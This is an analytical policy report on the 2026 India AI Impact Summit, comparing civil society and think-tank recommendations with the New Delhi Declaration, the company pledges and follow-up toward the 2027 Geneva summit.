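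The report also criticised the national AI guidelines for referring to "vulnerable groups" without discussing the specific harms that religious minorities and oppressed castes face. Ravindran, who led the drafting of the guidelines, also helped create IndiCASA, a research dataset that names caste and religion directly. Researchers can probably be more frank in a dataset than in a government document, but the dataset's results have limited influence because it is not a government document.

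The AI Now Institute objected to the summit's vocabulary. It worked with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, and The Maybe, which makes a podcast on technology and power, to run twelve interviews on terms such as "sovereignty", "human capital" and "open source". The partners felt that global summits had co-opted these words, according to Computer Says Maybe's *Lingo Bingo at the India AI Summit*. Deshmukh and Samdub (2026), in *Beyond Impact Lingo*, described the problem as people using the "right" words "to have the wrong conversations".

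Their clearest example was "democratisation". The AI Now Institute wrote in January that the summit could use the word to challenge the few companies that control data and computing power, or could settle for wider access, which the institute summarised as "more compute, and everyone gets an LLM" (a large language model). It asked whether Indian start-ups would then be anything more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies".

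Its best evidence is India's digital payment system, which ORF and many officials treat as a model. The system runs on an open protocol, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it. This weakens ORF's claim that digital public infrastructure avoids dependence on large platforms, because an open protocol lets small companies in but doesn't stop a large one from winning most of the customers.

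Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in an interview for the AI Now Institute that a country gains little control from having its own servers if people in Silicon Valley or Beijing still decide how the models on them behave. Tang called this "still a form of digital colonialism" and proposed benchmarks for local harms. A government could use the results to keep a foreign model out of its schools and workplaces. Civil society groups would audit the systems and try to break them. The proposal is similar to what CeRAI was building, but adds consequences for models that do badly.

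The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) assessed the summit's agenda in *India AI Summit* (2026), which came out after the event and so could not have influenced the agenda. The institute wanted mandatory human rights due diligence, in which companies look for and correct abuses in their operations and supply chains. It also drew attention to data labellers and content moderators, who often work for low pay through subcontractors in poorer countries. These workers are easy to overlook in a debate about who gets to use AI, because they already work in the industry.

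### What inclusion would mean for a farmer

The crop advice service shows how differently these groups understood inclusion. Chaudhuri considers it inclusive because it reaches 16 million farmers in languages they speak. A tester using CeRAI's tools would check whether the advice is as accurate in Odia as in Hindi. The rights groups would ask whether the farmers agreed to the use of their data, who profits from it, and whether the farmers could have the service changed or withdrawn.

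Most of the groups held more than one of these views. ORF wanted people in developing countries to be "co-creators" of AI, and Lele and Pradhan wanted civil society to help write policy. But the aims compete for time and money. Asking farmers for meaningful consent and testing in 20 languages both slow the rollout.

Better tests will not settle the dispute over power. Even if engineers raised the accuracy of Maharashtra's speech tool to 95%, the police would still be judging people's nationality by their accent, and rights groups would still want it stopped. But farmers with a legal right to reject bad advice need a way to recognize it. The case for funding local tests first is strong because, if someone publishes the results, both officials and critics could use them.

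### Common ground with the frontier-risk groups

These groups came closest to the AI safety organisations on local testing. The Future of Life Institute wanted countries to audit AI systems themselves and to support safety tests in many languages, and CeRAI was building tools that could help with both. Some ORF events also dealt with more advanced risks. At a session in Geneva with Carnegie India and India's mission to the United Nations, participants discussed how failures might spread between connected AI agents, including agents their owners had abandoned. A panel in New Delhi called for early warning of risks from technologies with military uses.

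Both sides also supported cooperation among middle powers. ORF's coalitions resemble the alliance that Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute proposed. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a summit session on frontier safety that looked at how developing countries could act together and avoid becoming "rule-takers".

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* offered perhaps the best compromise. It recommended that the summit commission a review of AI's benefits and harms in developing countries, led by researchers from those countries. The review would be modeled on the International AI Safety Report but focus on local concerns, such as biometric surveillance and the exploitation of data workers. It would give rights groups a place to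 present their evidence and ministers a list of uses that work.

There was less agreement about which risks deserve attention. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate complained that speculation about existential risk had distracted governments from current harms. Tang said that people in Taiwan talk about the organised fraud they face now, not about future extinction.

On enforcement, however, the rights groups were closer to PauseAI than to most of the Indian institutes. The rights groups and PauseAI wanted binding rules and independent checks, while ORF warned against rigid rules and Lele and Pradhan preferred voluntary frameworks. A rights group and a frontier safety group could therefore support the same audit law for different reasons, and an Indian official could oppose it without rejecting either group's account of the risks.

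Incident reporting had the widest support. CeRAI, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Mathias Cormann of the OECD all asked for some form of it, though they would still have to agree on what follows a report. Cormann's plan depends on companies admitting failures without fear of penalties, while the rights groups want companies to be liable for harm. Companies will file fewer reports if they expect them to become evidence in court, so any government that wants both reporting and liability will have to decide which reports to protect.

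## Which recommendations were taken up?

The summit produced a declaration by governments, two pledges by AI companies and a set of papers from the working groups. These texts included recommendations for skills training and for tests in more languages, but not recommendations to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

### The declaration

The New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has fewer than 1,000 words and one section for each of the seven working groups. Most sections state an aim and then "take note of" or "recognize" what the group produced. Taking note of a document does not commit a government to following it, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

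The safety section is titled "Secure and Trusted AI", although the group behind it was called Safe and Trusted AI. In it, governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", and technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. As Singh and colleagues point out, the word "safety" does not appear in the text. The words "risk" and "rights" are also missing, so rights groups and frontier-risk groups had equally little to quote.

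In his Carnegie India essay on the subject, Tejas Bharadwaj sees the new vocabulary as part of a wider shift. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both countries had refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed Delhi's, as did China and Russia. Dropping the word "safety" probably made endorsement easier for the United States. Britain had complained that the Paris text did too little on national security, so it may have welcomed a section on security in Delhi's.

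Published figures differ because more countries endorsed the declaration after the summit. On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, when the news agency IANS published *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia joined later, bringing the total to 92. The ministry lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice. South Africa and Nigeria are not on the list, a notable gap for a summit meant to represent the Global South.

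### The company pledges

Companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, including Amazon. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

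Fortune described these as "safety commitments", but neither deals with dangerous capabilities. In Singh and Ravindran, Ravindran defends them by arguing that governments cannot make policy without measurements. He counts job displacement as a safety issue, because he does not think AI is ready to act independently. That is a fair case for collecting usage data, but the data would do little about the risks that the frontier-safety groups raised, because it would not show whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

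Ravindran said "we also kept the commitments lightweight" in the guarantees they required. This is the closest thing to an official explanation for the absence of the safety guarantees that the Future of Life Institute wanted.

Ravindran said the process was "unfortunately sidetracked when two companies declined to sign" the commitments, which were voluntary and undemanding. He did not name the companies or give their reasons. His account is plausible because he was close enough to the process to know, but it is unconfirmed. The quote comes from an automatic transcript that may contain errors, and the Carnegie India essay that counts the signatories does not mention a refusal.

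The first pledge required little new from at least one signatory, Anthropic, which had been publishing data on how people use its Claude models in its Economic Index since February 2025. The pledge on languages seems to have taken more work. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy. One of them, Jhalak Kakkar, heads the Delhi law centre that says it helped the Global Network Initiative shape the pledge, so this is partly a participant's account.

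Companies pledged to provide usage data and to test models in more languages, but they did so in a document separate from the declaration. The declaration, which 90 governments endorsed, mentions neither subject and did not ask companies for either. *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, mistakenly credits the declaration with promoting usage data and stronger multilingual models. It says the promotion of usage data reflects the coalition's own research.

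### The Commons, the guidance note and the network

In the declaration, governments recognised the "development" of the Trusted AI Commons, the shared repository that CeRAI's December conclave had discussed. But Ravindran said in June that the Commons had not received enough money for development work, so at first it would only collect and publicise what others build. He hoped gaps in the collection would later attract research. India is to host the Commons, and the OECD has agreed to highlight its resources in the OECD's own repositories.

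The guidance note lists the issues a national AI policy should address, including regulation, training and access to computing power, and lets each country decide how to address them. Twenty-two countries endorsed it. Ravindran thinks almost none of them would have supported a prescriptive version. He is probably right, because the separate papers already had much less support than the declaration. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to AI resources, even though it is also non-binding.

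Incident reporting, which had wide support before the summit, does not appear in the declaration. It may be in the guidance note. Ravindran said the note adopted parts of the system described in India's national guidelines, which includes incident reporting, but he did not say which parts.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI brings together research institutes and civil society organisations, mainly from developing countries. Ravindran, who is involved in it, calls it an "unofficial deliverable" that has the IndiaAI Mission's blessing, though no government backs it. It is missing from the twelve documents in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*. Without official status, the network is freer to publish results that embarrass a government. But it is not entitled to public money, and companies are not obliged to let it test their unreleased models.

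### Requests and results

In the table, "absent" means that a request is in neither the declaration nor the company pledges.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI in more languages | Future of Life Institute, CeRAI | Adopted in the second company pledge |
| Share testing tools between countries | CeRAI | Adopted in the declaration, without enough funding |
| Use a Global South network to build testing capacity | Future of Life Institute | Network launched without official status |
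| Invest in AI skills | Observer Research Foundation | Adopted in the declaration |
| Plan data centres together with energy and water | Observer Research Foundation | Adopted in part: the declaration covers energy-efficient AI |
| Agree a plan for a "CERN for AI" | Future of Life Institute | Absent |
| Obtain safety guarantees from developers | Future of Life Institute | Absent |
| Require tests before deployment | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI | Absent |
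| Hold summits more often | Future of Life Institute | Absent |
| Limit data extraction through consent or fair payment | Observer Research Foundation, Future of Life Institute | Absent |
| Pass binding law with liability for harm | Center for the Study of Organized Hate | Absent |

A match between a recommendation and an outcome does not show that one caused the other. The Future of Life Institute's paper came out too late to have started the network, even if the correct date is 11 February, as given on the web page that introduces it (Bello, *FLI’s Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The paper described the network as "set to be announced" under the leadership of the Digital Futures Lab, so the institute was supporting a plan that others had already made.

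It was less well informed about the "CERN for AI", as the action plan it had expected is not among the official documents. In April, Bharadwaj was still only proposing that Switzerland open discussions on a "CERN-like institution". His version would audit AI models for countries and start-ups that cannot afford to do so themselves, whereas the institute's version would give researchers the computing power to develop and test models.

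The Observer Research Foundation's success on skills is also little evidence of its influence, because the government had given skills their own working group. The evidence is just as weak on energy, where governments "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient AI but leave out the joint planning that the foundation wanted.

The need for such planning grew during the summit. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for renewable-powered data centres. Adarsh Ranjan, in another of the Carnegie India essays, cites estimates that water use by India's data centres will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. Most of the centres are in five urban areas short of water, including Mumbai, Delhi and Chennai. Ranjan calls the lack of binding sustainability requirements a "significant gap" and wants the government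 to set conditions before companies build. More efficient models would not solve the problem if companies build enough new data centres in the same cities.

The summits have regressed on testing models before deployment. According to Bharadwaj, countries and companies agreed at Bletchley Park that states would test the next generation of models before release. The New Delhi summit produced no such agreement, although the models had become far more capable.

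The summit could not grant the Future of Life Institute's request that BRICS make AI safety a shared commitment, because only the bloc could do that. Every BRICS member except South Africa endorsed the Delhi declaration, so those members can agree on a text about AI, but the declaration does not contain the word "safety".

### How observers judged the outcome

The most common criticism was that the summit created no binding obligations. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes a declaration of principles with no accountability mechanisms or means of enforcement. To address this, it proposes that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scientific panel develop measurable indicators and shared standards. Amnesty International concluded that the summit had failed to rein in destructive practices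 by governments. Cyrus Hodes of AI Safety Connect criticized the company pledges more narrowly, for not covering risk assessment before deployment.

These critics are right about the texts, but earlier summits had no means of enforcement either. A binding declaration would almost certainly have lost US support, because the United States opposes global governance of AI. Hodes's complaint is therefore the most useful of the three. Companies had already made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul, so the organisers could have asked for more on risk assessment without seeking a treaty.

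Ravindran rejects the idea that the summit neglected safety, but his figure of more than 60% of events also includes events on access. Carnegie India's notes to the podcast list the categories as safety, trust and cross-border collaboration. The notes omit access, which makes the figure sound much more like a measure of safety than Ravindran's own description does.

The word count in the declaration has limits too. A text can promote safety without using the word, and the Commons could do so if it collects good tests. But the word count reflects what governments were willing to sign, while the other figure reflects what people talked about. The word count therefore matters more to an organisation that came to Delhi to obtain commitments.

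Some of the groups with better access were more positive. *From Delhi to Geneva*, which the Global Network Initiative wrote with the Delhi law centre, praised the wider range of participants and a discussion of governance grounded in real conditions. This praise is about who took part and doesn't contradict the criticism of the texts.

In their July update to the Oxford Martin memo, Velasco and colleagues attribute the problem to how the summit series works. They acknowledge that participation is growing but say that informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat limit the long-term effect on policy. They want a more durable secretariat and technical meetings between summits, as well as the two tracks. A secretariat would be the easiest of these to defend to developing countries, because it excludes nobody. It could also check whether the thirteen companies keep their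 promises.

### Since February 2026

Progress on the summit's own projects has been uneven. The Global AI Impact Commons, the economic growth group's collection of case studies of successful AI projects, had a working website by April. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now piloting. The Trusted AI Commons, a sister project for testing tools, was slower. In June, Ravindran said that his team had begun gathering resources for it and would announce it "soon". If it has opened since then, it has attracted little attention.

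Companies had also still only promised the usage data in June, when Ravindran spoke of the measurements they "are promising to make". He added that, however the follow-up went, there was now at least a "headline commitment" to thinking about the Global South. That is a low standard, and nobody outside the companies can yet hold them to a higher one.

India's national safety institute has also made slow progress. The Future of Life Institute's timeline records it as "set up" in January 2025, but an opinion article published 20 months later, on 1 October 2026, was headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026). One article is weak evidence of the institute's progress, but that headline would be unlikely if the institute were testing models publicly.

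The Indian government has started using the word "safe" again. At the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh said that India wanted AI to be "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive". According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he also said that the Delhi summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. None of these three principles is in the declaration, though he was speaking of the summit as a whole.

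The Future of Life Institute had asked for shorter gaps between summits, but the next one will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, 16 months after Delhi. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Ireland and Saudi Arabia planned their own summits for later in 2026, which were expected to be more regional. The United Arab Emirates will host the main event in 2028.

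The Swiss government has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the 2027 Geneva summit, and its priorities include using AI to spread prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, will lead the preparations. Her appointment may encourage supporters of a "CERN for AI", but the published plans do not include one.

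Outside groups will again have pre-summit events and consultations, now called "Road to Geneva". The Swiss have also barred sponsors from influencing the strategy, the official agenda or the political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This could address some of the complaints about corporate influence in Delhi, but the rule covers only sponsorship money, so companies can still lobby governments directly.

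Both sides of the Delhi debate have asked for the Geneva summit to produce more than principles. *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), published in April by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, reported that the people it consulted felt "clear frustration" with summits that produce little beyond principles. Ravindran wants more outcomes that countries can act on, a continued focus on the Global South and more money to continue the work. The federal councillor Albert Rösti said in July that Switzerland wanted governance to be "operational" and developing countries to take part, but the government has not yet said which commitments it will seek.

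Some requests missing from the Delhi texts have since reappeared elsewhere. The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These aims overlap with what AI Safety Connect, PauseAI and the OECD's Mathias Cormann had wanted.
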